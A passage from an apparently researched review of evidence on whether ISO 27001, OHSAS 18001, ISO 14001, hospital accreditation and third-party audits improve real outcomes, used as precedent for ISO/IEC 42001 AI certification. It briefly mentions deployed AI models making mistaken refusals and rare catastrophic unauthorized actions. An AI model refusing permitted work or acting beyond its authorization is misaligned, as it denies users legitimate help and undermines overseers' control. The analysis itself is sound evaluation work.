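ISO/IEC 27001 is the best available precedent for ISO/IEC 42001 because it uses the same kind of control catalogue and its certificates often cover software services. A good study would follow certified firms and similar uncertified ones for several years and count the breaches at each. No large study of this kind appears to exist, so nobody knows whether ISO/IEC 27001 certification reduces breaches.

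For information security, the closest thing to an outcome study is a bachelor's thesis. Pandey (2025), in *A meta-analytical evaluation of ISO 27001's control domains*, compared certified and uncertified organizations using 40 major data breaches. A list of breaches leaves out the firms that had none, so it can't show how often certified firms are breached. For example, if 10 of the 40 breaches had happened at certified firms, their breach rate would be higher than other firms' if 5% of all comparable firms were certified, but lower if half were.

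*No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014-2015*, an article by PECB, a company that sells certification, makes a claim with the same flaw. By PECB's own figures, only about 24,000 companies worldwide were certified in 2014. If 5% of the firms large enough to suffer a huge breach were certified, and certification made no difference, a list of the ten largest breaches would still include no certified firm about 60% of the time (0.95^10).

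Several researchers have instead examined how stock markets react when a firm obtains the certificate. They calculate the abnormal return, the change in the firm's share price that movements in the whole market don't explain. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) found negative abnormal returns for 76 ISO/IEC 27001 certifications between 2001 and 2018. It found positive abnormal returns for 145 awards of Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic security measures, between 2014 and 2018. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value of the firm*, by contrast, found positive returns for 111 announcements of ISO/IEC 27001 certification.

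Even if these studies' results were consistent, they would measure only what investors believed. Share prices might rise because investors expect new contracts from customers who insist on certification, or fall because they expect high costs, even if the firm's security has not changed.

Surveys of certified firms can't fill the gap either, because managers who have spent a year on certification have reason to call it worthwhile and can't report breaches that their firms never noticed. Mirtsch and colleagues (2021) asked 125 firms that used ISO/IEC 27001 about their motives, obstacles and the effects they experienced, and noted that there was little company-level research on security management.

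Undetected breaches would be a problem for a better study too. A certified firm that monitors its network more closely may discover break-ins it would have missed before, so its recorded breaches could rise even as actual breaches fall. Firms with a lot of valuable data also attract more attacks and probably have more reason to seek certification, so certified firms could suffer more breaches without being more careless. A breach may also come through a product or office outside the certificate's scope.

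### Why injuries may respond better

Injuries are unusually easy to count. An employer, an insurer and a doctor will normally agree on whether a worker has broken an arm, though some lesser injuries may go unrecorded. Governments also require both certified and uncertified employers to report many injuries, so researchers can compare the two groups using the same records. There is no equivalent register of software defects or weak passwords.

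Injuries also cost the employer money. Lo and colleagues list compensation, medical treatment and insurance premiums among the direct costs, and overtime, lost working days, staff turnover and training replacements among the indirect costs. A factory manager therefore has a reason to prevent accidents even if no customer asks for a certificate. By contrast, when a company leaks personal data, much of the harm may fall on its customers, and the company may save money in the short run by doing less about security.

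The cause of an injury is often visible as well. If several workers cut their hands on the same machine, a supervisor can fit a guard and see within weeks whether the cuts stop. This suits the plan-do-check-act cycle, which depends on someone being able to check whether a change worked. *Analysis of the relationship between the adoption of the OHSAS 18001 and business performance* (Lafuente and Abad, 2018) found support for this idea. Among Spanish firms between 2006 and 2009, the benefits of OHSAS 18001 were weaker where work relied on know-how that is hard to write down and where the consequences of an action were hard to see.

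On the other hand, the law and the cost of accidents push uncertified employers to prevent injuries too. Lo and colleagues point out that most American manufacturers already had a safety management system, often for decades, before they considered OHSAS 18001. Studies of certification may therefore be comparing one working system with another, which leaves less room for improvement. That could partly explain why the Danish study found no improvement after certification.

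Accident counts are also more useful for preventing frequent injuries than rare disasters. A warehouse with 100 minor injuries a year can soon tell whether a new procedure works, but a chemical plant that might have one explosion in 30 years cannot learn this from its accident count. Deployed AI models have both frequent and rare failures. An AI company may find thousands of mistaken refusals in its logs every day and could use them to test a change in its procedures, but it would have too few cases to test whether the change prevents a rare, catastrophic unauthorized action.

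## Pollution and legal compliance at sites certified to ISO 14001

As with injuries, there are official records of pollution at both certified and uncertified sites. Under a law passed in 1986, American factories that make or use more than a set quantity of a listed toxic chemical must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year how much of it they release. The EPA publishes the figures in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory. Regulators also record which plants are breaking air-pollution rules, and for how long.

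Two large studies of the first American plants certified to ISO 14001 seem to disagree. Potoski and Prakash found that certification improved compliance with the law. King and colleagues found that plants with an environmental management system went on to pollute less, but detected no further benefit from certifying the system.

### Months out of compliance

Potoski and Prakash examined 3,709 plants that emitted enough to count as major sources of air pollution. By the end of 2001, 151 of them (4%) had certified to ISO 14001. For each plant, they measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 when regulators listed it as out of compliance, either for a pollutant or for the procedures in its operating permit. Regulators usually list a plant this way only after a formal warning and several further steps. The average plant was out of compliance 11.4% of the time.

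Plants that certify may differ from others in unrecorded ways, so Potoski and Prakash used a two-step model. The first step predicts which plants certify, based on their size, industry, emissions, past violations and inspections, neighborhood, and state laws. The second step predicts how long each plant was out of compliance, based on whether it had certified and on most of the same characteristics. A plant that certified despite a low predicted chance probably had an unrecorded reason, such as a new manager who wanted to repair relations with the regulator. The model estimates whether such plants also had unexpectedly good or bad compliance records, and adjusts the estimated effect of certification accordingly.

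Certification reduced the time sites spent out of compliance by an estimated 7.7 percentage points, which Potoski and Prakash equate to about 25 days a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 14 points, so the benefit could be very small or very large.

A plant's unrecorded reasons for certifying may also affect its compliance, so the effect of the certificate itself is hard to isolate. One way to isolate it is to use a factor that makes plants more likely to certify but has no other influence on compliance. Potoski and Prakash used emissions. They argued that American clean-air rules mostly prescribe equipment and reporting procedures, so a plant does not break more rules just because it emits more.

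This assumption may be wrong, because a plant with high emissions probably has more equipment that can fail and more permit conditions to break. Even a small direct effect of emissions on compliance would matter, because so few plants certify. Suppose that 2% of low-emission plants and 6% of high-emission plants certify, and that certification reduces a plant's time out of compliance by 7.7 points. Certification would then lower the high-emission group's average by only 0.3 points more than the low-emission group's (4% of 7.7). If high emissions directly added 0.3 points to the time out of compliance, they would hide the benefit completely. But if regulators watch big emitters closely and so keep them careful, the estimate would overstate the benefit of certification.

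Potoski and Prakash checked the assumption by adding emissions to the second step, which lets emissions affect the outcome directly, and their result held. This is reassuring, but it leaves the model without any factor that affects only certification. The estimate then rests on the assumption that the unrecorded influences follow a bell curve, which is hard to verify with 151 certified plants.

The estimated effect of certification depends heavily on the adjustments. Potoski and Prakash report that, before adjustment, certified plants spent an average of about 11.4% of the time out of compliance and the others about 12.5%, a difference of only one point. One of these figures is probably wrong, because uncertified plants make up 96% of the sample and their average should be almost the same as the overall average, which the paper also gives as 11.4%. If the figure for certified plants is correct,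 the model implies that without certification they would have spent about 19% of the time out of compliance, a much worse record than most plants had.

The plants' earlier records offer some support for this. Plants that complied throughout 1995 and 1996 had about a 1% chance of certifying, as did plants that were out of compliance throughout. Plants that were out of compliance about half the time had a 1.8% chance. Potoski and Prakash estimated a benefit of 6.5 points among plants with perfect earlier records. They concluded that certification helps poor performers more, but the difference between 6.5 and 7.7 is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

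They also acknowledged having no data on other voluntary programs the plants had joined, which may explain part of the result. Another weakness is that some plants may have certified partway through 2000 or 2001, in which case part of their compliance record predates the certificate.

### Having a system and certifying it

Most studies of ISO 14001 assume that certified sites have a management system and uncertified sites don't. King and colleagues tried to measure certification and the presence of a management system separately at 7,899 American manufacturing plants between 1995 and 2001. About 7% of these plants eventually became certified.

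King and colleagues measured pollution by weighting the waste a plant generated by its toxicity and comparing the result with what they would expect from a plant of its size in its industry. They expressed the difference in standard deviations, a common measure of spread, and reversed the sign so that a higher score means a cleaner plant. They had to infer which plants had a management system from reports to the Toxics Release Inventory, in which plants also describe changes they have made to reduce pollution and where the ideas came from. They counted a plant as having a working system if it named as a source an internal pollution audit, an audit tracing materials through the plant, team management or a formal employee-suggestion program. By this test, plants had a system in 48% of the yearly observations.

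They then estimated how each plant's score changed from one year to the next:

score next year = 0.19 × score this year + 0.08 (if it has a system) + 0.06 (if it is certified) + a constant for each plant + a constant for each year

The plant constants remove the influence of anything that stays the same at one site, such as its location or the age of its buildings, but not of things that change, such as a new manager. A gain of 0.08 is modest. If scores follow a bell curve, it would move a plant from the middle of its industry past about 3% of its competitors.

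King and colleagues concluded that having an environmental management system was associated with improvement, but found no significant evidence that certification added to it. The two estimates are closer than this conclusion suggests. Because their sample was so large, they reported significance only at the 1% level. The estimate for certification has a standard error of 0.03 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 0.12, so the data are compatible with no added benefit or with one as large as the benefit of the system itself. King and colleagues warned against taking the lack of significant evidence as proof that certification does nothing, because most plants had been certified only briefly.

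They also cautioned that their measure could miss a good system at a plant that had made its improvements earlier and had nothing new to report. It apparently missed many, since every certified plant must have a management system but their estimates imply that only about 60% of certified plants passed the test in a typical year. King and colleagues argued that such errors make a real link between systems and lower pollution harder to find. However, the measure is also biased in the other direction, because a plant passes only by reporting a change meant to reduce pollution, and part of the following year's improvement may be that change taking effect. The findings are therefore better evidence for systems that lead to changes on the factory floor than for systems in general.

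Certified plants were dirtier than others in their industry by 0.18 standard deviations, which contradicts the idea that the certificate signals a clean plant. King and colleagues suggested that if the standard contains useful practices, poor performers may gain the most from certifying. The more useful a management standard is, the less its certificate may indicate about how well a company performed beforehand. If this also applies to ISO/IEC 42001, a buyer can't assume that certified AI suppliers started out more careful than the rest.

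The pressures that led plants to adopt a system also differed from those that led them to certify it. Plants in states with stricter environmental regulation were more likely to have a system, but no more likely to certify it. After Ford, GM and Toyota announced that they would prefer certified sites, suppliers to car assemblers were much more likely to certify, though they had been no more likely to have a system beforehand. King and colleagues suggested that distant car companies need a certificate because, unlike regulators, they can't see for themselves how a plant manages its pollution.

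### How far the two studies agree

King and colleagues considered their results consistent with those of Potoski and Prakash, who did not separate the effect of certification from that of the management system behind it. If management systems reduce violations and certified plants are more likely to have them, certified plants will comply better even if the certificate itself has no effect.

This can explain the whole effect only if hardly any uncertified plants had a complete system, or if the true effect is near the bottom of Potoski and Prakash's wide range. Otherwise, certification itself must have contributed. If 48% of uncertified plants had a system, and all certified plants did, the two groups differed by 52 percentage points. To produce a gap of 7.7 points in the time out of compliance, a system would then have to cut that time by about 15 points (7.7 ÷ 0.52), which is more than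 the average plant spent out of compliance. But some plants probably passed King and colleagues' test with little more than a suggestion program. If hardly any uncertified plants had a complete system, a system would need to cut the time by only about 8 points.

The studies also differ in whether they measured pollution or legal compliance. A plant can return to compliance by repairing a monitor or filing a late report, without producing any less waste. ISO 14001 requires an organization to keep track of its legal obligations, so certification might improve compliance more than it reduces pollution. An AI company might likewise keep better records for regulators after certification while its models behave as before.

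This can't be the whole explanation, because Potoski and Prakash also published a study of emissions in 2005. *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019) cites it as evidence that certified American plants reduced toxic emissions faster than uncertified ones.

### Differences among certified plants

*Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) examined how well certified plants had implemented ISO 14001 and compared their environmental performance with that of uncertified plants. Neither certified plants as a whole nor those that had implemented the standard poorly differed significantly from uncertified plants, but those that had implemented it well performed better.

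The theory of decoupling, in which some firms adopt a standard largely for show, predicts this result. The result doesn't establish that good implementation caused the better performance, since competent managers may both follow the standard carefully and run a cleaner plant. Either way, outsiders have difficulty telling the two kinds of plant apart, because both hold the same certificate and the audit reports that might distinguish them are normally confidential.

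A 12-year comparison in Sweden found no clear benefit from certification. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* followed 66 manufacturers with a certified system and 50 with no environmental management system, and took account of what the certified firms had been doing before they adopted theirs. The rate of improvement did not change significantly more in one group than in the other in any of six environmental areas. The results hinted that certified firms did better on energy use and waste, and uncertified firms on air emissions.

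The Swedish study compared certified firms with firms that had no management system, so it tested the system and the certificate together. Even the combination made no detectable difference, which is hard to reconcile with either American study. But with only 116 firms, the study could easily have missed a gain as small as the one King and colleagues found.

Nemati and colleagues suspected that the effect of certification depends on how much a plant pollutes. They also pointed out that certification could raise a plant's total emissions by attracting customers and increasing production, unless the plant also pollutes less per unit. Their data covered 678 American makers of cars, aircraft, ships and other transport equipment in 2013, of which 37 were certified to ISO 14001.

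The study found a significant reduction in toxic releases only at the 90th percentile, among plants with unusually high releases. The estimated reduction there is about 27%, with a confidence interval from 22% to 99%. For plants with lower releases, the estimated reductions were larger, but so uncertain that the true effect could have been zero or an increase. The study therefore doesn't show that certification works only for heavy polluters. It also relies on very few cases. If the certified plants were spread evenly, only about four would be in the top tenth.

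The method may also overstate the effect of ISO 14001 certification. Nemati and colleagues needed a factor that makes plants more likely to obtain ISO 14001 but doesn't otherwise affect pollution, and they chose certification to the quality standard ISO 9001. But King and colleagues had found that plants certified for quality were more likely to have a working environmental management system, whether or not they certified it. If such systems reduce pollution, plants with ISO 9001 would tend to pollute less even without ISO 14001 certification, and the method would wrongly attribute that difference to ISO 14001. In *The effect of ISO 14001 on environmental performance*, Arimura, Darnall and colleagues (2016) warned more generally that the usual methods of this type may not adequately correct for self-selection. They also found that the standard's effect on pollution varied by country and by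 type of environmental impact.

### Mexico and China

Where governments enforce environmental law weakly, a private certificate might matter more because it fills a gap, or less because nobody punishes firms that ignore it. *What Drives Voluntary Eco-Certification in Mexico?* used records of about 59,000 facilities and found that, on average, a fine from the environmental regulator roughly doubled a plant's likelihood of certifying to ISO 14001, an effect that lasted three years. This finding is at odds with the common worry that such programs attract only plants that are already clean.

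Regulators can push plants with poor records into a voluntary program. In the United States, according to Nemati and colleagues, the EPA would also reduce the penalty for a violation if the plant had an active environmental management system at the time. Such pressures make before-and-after comparisons unreliable, because plants may certify just after an unusually bad year.

*The effect of ISO 14001 on environmental regulatory compliance in China* (McGuire, 2014) used a survey of manufacturers and found that certification increased compliance with environmental regulations. The effect remained after McGuire corrected for self-selection by modeling certification and compliance together, much as Potoski and Prakash did.

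Another study of Chinese firms, *The Interplay Between Private and Public Regulations*, combined a survey of manufacturers with several years of inspection records for listed companies. In both datasets, the government inspected firms less often after they adopted ISO 14001. A drop in recorded violations may therefore reflect fewer inspections rather than better compliance. If a factory has a 20% chance of being caught on any one visit, the chance that inspectors catch it at least once a year is 67% with five visits (1 − 0.8^5). With two visits, it falls to 36%, even if the factory pollutes just as much.

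The same problem could affect the American compliance study. Potoski and Prakash controlled for how often regulators inspected each plant in 1995 and 1996, but not in 2000 and 2001, the years for which the study measured compliance. If regulators visited certified plants less often by then, some of the apparent improvement could be due to violations that nobody discovered.

### A review of 94 papers

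Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues (2017), in *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001*, reviewed research published from 1996 to 2015. Their search of three databases found 2,796 papers. They kept 263 peer-reviewed papers on the standard's adoption or effects, then discarded 169 of these because the methods were weak or poorly described. Most of the remaining 94 reported benefits.

| Outcome | Papers that examined it | Papers that found a significant improvement |
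|---|---|---|
| Compliance with regulations | 14 | 14 |
| Use of energy and resources | 13 | 12 |
| Environmental risks and safety | 8 | 7 |
| Waste | 19 | 16 |
| Environmental performance in general | 14 | 9 |
| Air pollution | 16 | 10 |
| Water pollution | 6 | 2 |

Boiral and colleagues questioned these numbers. In 81% of the papers, the evidence of environmental impact came from people's opinions, and only 14% used databases such as the Toxics Release Inventory. Among the papers that identified their respondents, about three quarters relied on environmental managers, many of whom had introduced the standard themselves. Only 17% of the papers addressed the risk that respondents would give answers that made them look good.

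The choice of research questions also biased the results. About three quarters of the papers focused on whether the standard worked and on its positive aspects, and drawbacks tended to appear only in papers designed to measure them. Those papers reported high costs, excessive paperwork and superficial adoption. Some of the more critical papers found that certified firms managed their environmental impact better than before, but in most cases they found no substantial advantage over systems firms had designed themselves. This fits King and colleagues' finding that the benefit may come from having a system rather than certifying it.

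A tally of this kind counts a small survey as much as a study of thousands of plants, and a tiny improvement as much as a large one. It can also leave out a study's main point. For example, it lists the paper by King and colleagues among those that found no significant improvement in general performance, although that paper linked management systems to lower pollution.

The studies also came from an unrepresentative set of countries. Nearly half covered the United States, Spain or Canada, which together held less than 8% of the world's certificates. China held about 35% of the certificates but was the subject of only about 11% of the studies. Only nine studies followed organizations over time. This is a serious gap because most of the eight papers that considered the age of a certificate found the standard more effective at firms that had held it longer. If the effect does grow with time,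 studies of newly certified plants, including the two American ones, may have measured it too early.

The weakest result in the table, for water pollution, comes partly from studies that used physical measurements. Of the four papers that found no improvement in water pollution, at least two relied on recorded discharges or toxic releases, one for paper mills in Quebec and the other for factories in northern Spain. Most of the literature relies on opinion surveys, so its favorable average reflects managers' beliefs more than actual discharges.

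## Randomized experiments on management practices, accreditation and auditors

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned an ISO management-system certificate, but three have randomized something close to one element of certification: help with management practices in Indian textile mills, entry into an accreditation program for South African hospitals, and the terms on which pollution auditors work in Gujarat, India.

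Random assignment removes selection effects on average, but small groups can still differ by chance. This matters for the first two experiments, which involved only 17 firms and 20 hospitals.

### Management help in Indian textile mills

*Does Management Matter?* (2013) describes an experiment in which Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, starting in 2008, offered free consulting to cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai. The firms had about 270 employees on average. *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials, describes dirty factory floors and disorganized stores of yarn and spare parts. About 19% of the workforce only checked the cloth and mended defects.

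Consultants first spent about 15 days at each plant in both the treatment and comparison groups. They set up regular measurements of output, quality, stocks and energy use, and gave each plant a detailed analysis of its management with recommendations. The 11 firms in the treatment group then received four more months of help adopting 38 practices, at about 15 days a month per plant. For example, staff began recording defects by type, and managers analyzed these records every day to deal with the problems.

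The comparison firms received the same diagnosis and written advice, but not the four months of intensive help acting on it. Afterward, the consultants advised plants in both groups for about 1.5 days a month each in return for continued access to their data. The treated plants cut defects by roughly half and raised output by 9.4%. Their productivity (output relative to labor, materials, machines and other inputs) rose by about 17% in the first year. J-PAL reports an estimated profit gain of $325,000 per plant per year.

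Nobody offered these firms a certificate, so the gains can't have come from a better reputation for being certified or from customers who require certified suppliers. The gains fit the learning theory, in which firms improve because they learn more about their own work. Bloom and colleagues concluded that the firms had not adopted the practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. Managers had never heard of some of the practices and didn't believe that others would be profitable.

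An ISO 9001 certificate requires much less than this. The consultants chose the 38 practices and worked on them inside the mills for months, whereas a company seeking certification decides for itself how to meet the standard's general requirements. The consulting also cost around $250,000 per firm, according to PEDL (2017), a research program on firms in developing countries. By comparison, the estimates that Potoski and Prakash cited for setting up ISO 14001 and passing the first audit started at $25,000 per site.

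Firms with better management would probably have gained less, because these mills lacked routines that have been common in Europe, Japan and the United States for decades. The participants were also volunteers. According to an early draft of the paper, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2010) contacted 66 suitable firms, and 17 agreed to commit a day a week of senior managers' time. The volunteers resembled the other firms in size and earlier management ratings, but they may have been more willing to change.

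In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018) returned to the mills in 2017 and found that the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. A large gap with the comparison plants still remained, according to *India* (McKenzie, Bloom and colleagues, 2019), which documents the data from that visit. Yearly surveillance audits are supposed to prevent this kind of backsliding, so they might be what a certificate adds to the management system behind it, though the experiment did not test this.

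### Accreditation in South African hospitals

Hospital accreditation resembles ISO certification more closely, because outside surveyors compare an organization with a written standard and decide whether it passes. In 1998 the South African province of KwaZulu-Natal hired COHSASA, a nonprofit accreditation body, to take its public hospitals through such a program. In *The Impact of Accreditation on the Quality of Hospital Care*, Salmon, Heavens and colleagues (2003) used the gradual rollout as an experiment. They randomly selected 20 of the province's 53 public acute-care hospitals, assigned ten to start at once, and used the other ten, which waited about two years, as a comparison group.

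COHSASA's standards contained about 6,000 criteria in 28 areas, from management and laundry to resuscitation. Staff first assessed their own hospital against these criteria, and COHSASA checked the results and reported the gaps. Its facilitators then helped the hospital improve, which usually took 18 months to two years. Finally, surveyors who had not been involved in the preparation spent about three days at the hospital. To be accredited, a hospital had to meet certain critical criteria and score at least 80% in every area.

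The average compliance score rose from 48% to 78% across nine of the ten hospitals that started early (the tenth postponed its final survey), while it stayed at 43% in the waiting hospitals. On 424 critical criteria, the early group rose from 38% to 76% and the waiting group from 37% to 38%. COHSASA's staff or contractors did the scoring, and different teams did the final surveys in the two groups, which could have distorted the comparison somewhat. But the early group improved so much, and in nearly every area, that scoring differences are unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

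A separate research team measured eight quality indicators at all 20 hospitals, once in late 1999 and again about nine months later. The table shows average scores out of 100. The effect is the change in the early group minus the change in the waiting group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the program had no effect.

| Indicator | Early group | Waiting group | Effect | p-value |
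|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses' view of the hospital | 59.3 → 60.8 | 60.8 → 56.5 | +5.7 | 0.03 |
| Patient satisfaction | 86.9 → 91.5 | 87.0 → 90.1 | +1.5 | 0.48 |
| Patients' instruction about medicines | 42.9 → 43.1 | 41.5 → 40.0 | +1.7 | 0.40 |
| Finding medical records | 85.4 → 77.5 | 79.4 → 68.4 | +3.1 | 0.49 |
| Completeness of medical records | 47.1 → 49.1 | 48.6 → 44.9 | +5.7 | 0.11 |
| Completeness of surgical notes | 70.2 → 72.7 | 65.2 → 69.6 | −1.9 | 0.49 |
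| Labeling of medicines on wards | 66.0 → 81.8 | 45.6 → 49.6 | +11.8 | 0.11 |
| Sanitation | 59.7 → 62.8 | 50.2 → 55.7 | −2.4 | 0.64 |

Only the nurses' view differed significantly, mainly because it got worse in the waiting hospitals. Even this difference may be due to chance. If the program had no effect and the eight indicators were independent, the probability that at least one would have a p-value below 0.05 is about 34% (1 − 0.95^8).

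The gap between compliance and results is clearest in cleanliness. The surveyors' housekeeping score for the early group rose from 37% to 73%. Between the research team's two visits, however, the share of wards with soap rose only from 42% to 44%, and the share with working toilets fell from 85% to 77%. The theory of decoupling between means and ends predicts this pattern, but it could also mean that staff met the housekeeping criteria on paper and did little on the wards.

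However, the trial does not settle whether accreditation improves care, because Salmon and colleagues chose its size to detect changes in compliance scores. They expected those scores to rise by about 25 points, and three hospitals in each group would have been enough to detect that. The trial had ten in each group, too few to detect smaller changes in the quality indicators. For the labeling of medicines, the published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to +27 points, so the true effect could be zero or a large improvement. Other results are more precise. For patients' instruction about medicines, a similar calculation gives about −2 to +6 points, which rules out a gain close to the 34-point rise in the early group's compliance score for pharmacies.

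The study's timing may also have hidden some of the program's effect. The research team first visited about ten months after COHSASA's initial surveys of the early group, so any improvements in those months count as part of the baseline. Salmon and colleagues thought this unimportant because the two groups scored about the same on most indicators at the first visit. But the early group was already ahead on sanitation and labeling, and if the program had caused that lead, the table would understate its effect. By the second visit, the early hospitals scored 82 on labeling and the waiting hospitals 50, a gap of 32 points compared with the 11.8 in the table. With only ten hospitals in each group, however, the early group may have had better labeling before the program began.

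Nine months may be too short for new procedures to change care. By the end of the trial, only one hospital had full accreditation and two had an intermediate status, so the trial measures the effect of rising compliance more than the effect of accreditation itself. Salmon and colleagues analyzed the accredited hospital separately and found no significant improvement in its indicators, but one hospital is weak evidence.

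The indicators also left out the outcomes that matter most to patients. The researchers had planned to measure newborn deaths and surgical wound infections, but dropped both because the hospitals' records were incomplete or inconsistent. In a commentary published with the report, COHSASA's chief executive, Stuart Whittaker, and two co-authors blamed the disappointing results on poor timing and data collection errors. They had an interest in defending the program, though Salmon and colleagues acknowledged some of the same problems.

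A certification body could use the same waiting-list design for an ISO standard. If more firms applied than its auditors could handle in a year, it could set the order by lottery, and researchers could compare the first group with the firms still waiting. Because all the firms would have chosen to certify, the comparison would avoid the selection effect present in most studies. The waiting firms might start preparing early, though, so the experiment would measure the effects of the audit and certificate better than those of the management system.

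### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. A private audit firm visits three times a year, measures pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney smoke, and writes a report. As with ISO certification, the plant chooses and pays the auditor.

In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this arrangement for 233 plants chosen at random from 473. The other 240 kept the usual system (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

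| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid, on average about 24,000 rupees ($480) | A central fund paid 45,000 rupees ($900) |
| Re-measurement | Little oversight of any kind | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, without warning the plant |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, auditors received 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings |

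To check how honest the usual audit system was, the researchers also had the colleges re-measure pollution at a sample of the plants that had kept it. Auditors had reported 7% of readings for particulates, the fine particles in boiler smoke, as above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. About 73% of the auditors' particulate readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 29% of readings as within the limit when the colleges found them above it.

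The narrow band of readings below the limit points to fabrication, because a plant can't easily control its emissions that precisely. Even an honest auditor, though, might have recorded less pollution than an unannounced visitor, since plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day. Low audit prices also point to fabrication. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, far more than most plants paid, which suggests that auditors often didn't take a complete set of measurements.

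The usual system had rules meant to keep auditors honest. The regulator required qualified staff and recertified audit teams every two years. It limited each team to 15 plants a year and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose the right to work. Accreditation bodies supervise ISO auditors in a broadly similar way. In Gujarat, these rules did not keep auditors honest while the plants chose and paid them and hardly anyone repeated their measurements.

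Under the reform, auditors became 81% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Some false reporting appears to have continued, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings at the same plants. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the reformed plants, so the improvement can't be due only to more honest firms joining the reform.

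Plants under the reformed audit system then reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the usual system. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the reduction in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41, and it partly reflects a few extremely dirty plants under the usual system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reason to think the extreme readings were real, because other samples from the same plants were also very high.

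The share of readings within the legal limits rose by a statistically insignificant 2.7 percentage points. Many plants were so far over the limits that they could cut pollution substantially and still break the law. For example, plants that discharged wastewater without further treatment averaged 191 milligrams per liter on one standard measure of organic pollution, against a limit of 30.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, probably because an accurate report put them at the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when the reading was more than ten times the limit. Honest audits might have changed little if the regulator had not been willing to punish violators.

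Duflo and colleagues introduced the reform as a package and had too few plants to test each part separately. They also argued that some parts would fail on their own. If the central fund had paid more but nobody had repeated the measurements, an auditor could have kept the extra money and still made up the readings. If the colleges had repeated measurements but plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency. If auditors had been randomly assigned but their fees had not covered the laboratory costs, they would have had a reason to skip the tests.

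The experiment only hints at how much each part of the reform contributed. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, the pollution they reported at the reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, after adjusting for the trend. This suggests that the bonus helped, but it began at all the reformed plants at the same time, so something else that changed that year could be responsible. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges' visits to plants under the usual system also seemed to make the auditors there more accurate, apparently because they realized that someone might check their work too.

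The results may not fully apply to ISO certification. Duflo and colleagues listed ISO 14001 among the audits with the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's, but noted that auditors in markets with a few large firms have more reputation to lose. Auditors and plants in Gujarat told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, which may indicate an unusually corrupt market. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

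A more basic difference is what the auditors examine. In Gujarat, they measured pollution, a second team could repeat the measurement, and the result went to a regulator with power over the plant. An ISO auditor mainly judges whether an organization follows its own procedures, and the report normally stays confidential. Randomly assigning ISO auditors and paying them from a central fund might make them report more honestly, but they would still be reporting on procedures. The hospital trial suggests that even a large, real improvement in procedures need not bring an equally large improvement in results.

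The mills improved without any certificate, which shows that better processes can help on their own. But the consultants worked on specific faults and tracked defects and output directly, much as the Gujarat auditors measured pollution. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require, for a certificate, that someone the company did not choose measure how its AI systems behave and report the results to people who could act on them. An audit that included this as well as a review of procedures would be closer to these two experiments.

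## Interviews, surveys and failures inside certified organizations

Accident counts and pollution records show how certified firms perform, but not what their staff do with the management system between audits. To learn that, researchers have to ask the people who run the system or the auditors who inspect it. These people describe some firms that maintain the system mainly for the auditor's visit and others that use it every day.

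### Certified manufacturers in Greece

The number of ISO 14001 certificates in Greece more than doubled during the economic crisis, from 455 in 2009 to 1,025 in 2013. Iatridis and Kesidou (2018) interviewed environmental managers and owners at 45 certified manufacturers in Attica, the region around Athens, for *What Drives Substantive Versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*.

A firm's implementation counted as substantive if the firm worked through all four stages of the plan-do-check-act cycle in its daily operations. It counted as symbolic, a case of decoupling policy from practice, if the firm neglected some stages or produced its evidence at the last minute to pass the yearly audit. The interviewer asked managers to support their claims with records that an outside auditor would use, such as minutes of management reviews and lists of corrective actions. A firm that could not produce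 them did not count as substantive.

Only 16 of the 45 firms met this test.

| Stage | The 16 substantive firms | The other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Kept their policy and legal records up to date and measured progress toward their objectives | Had a policy, legal records and objectives, but did not closely follow changes in the law or did not collect data on progress |
| Do | Adapted the procedures to their own needs and used them daily | Had the documents, but regarded them as red tape that delayed production |
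| Check | Ran frequent internal audits | Gave little sign of frequent monitoring or measurement |
| Act | Recorded nonconformities and corrections and discussed them in management reviews | Updated documents just before the outside audit |

All 45 firms were certified, so their auditors had either missed the gaps in the right-hand column, tolerated them, or accepted the last-minute paperwork.

Most interviewees said they had sought the certificate to qualify for public contracts, which many saw as their best chance of surviving the crisis. They also said the government, itself short of money, could not check whether firms followed the standard. One environmental manager said the firm had to adopt it "to play the game the market requires" and saw no need to write everything down. The firms that took the standard seriously wanted instead to restore their reputation with foreign customers or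 to cut costs by using fewer resources.

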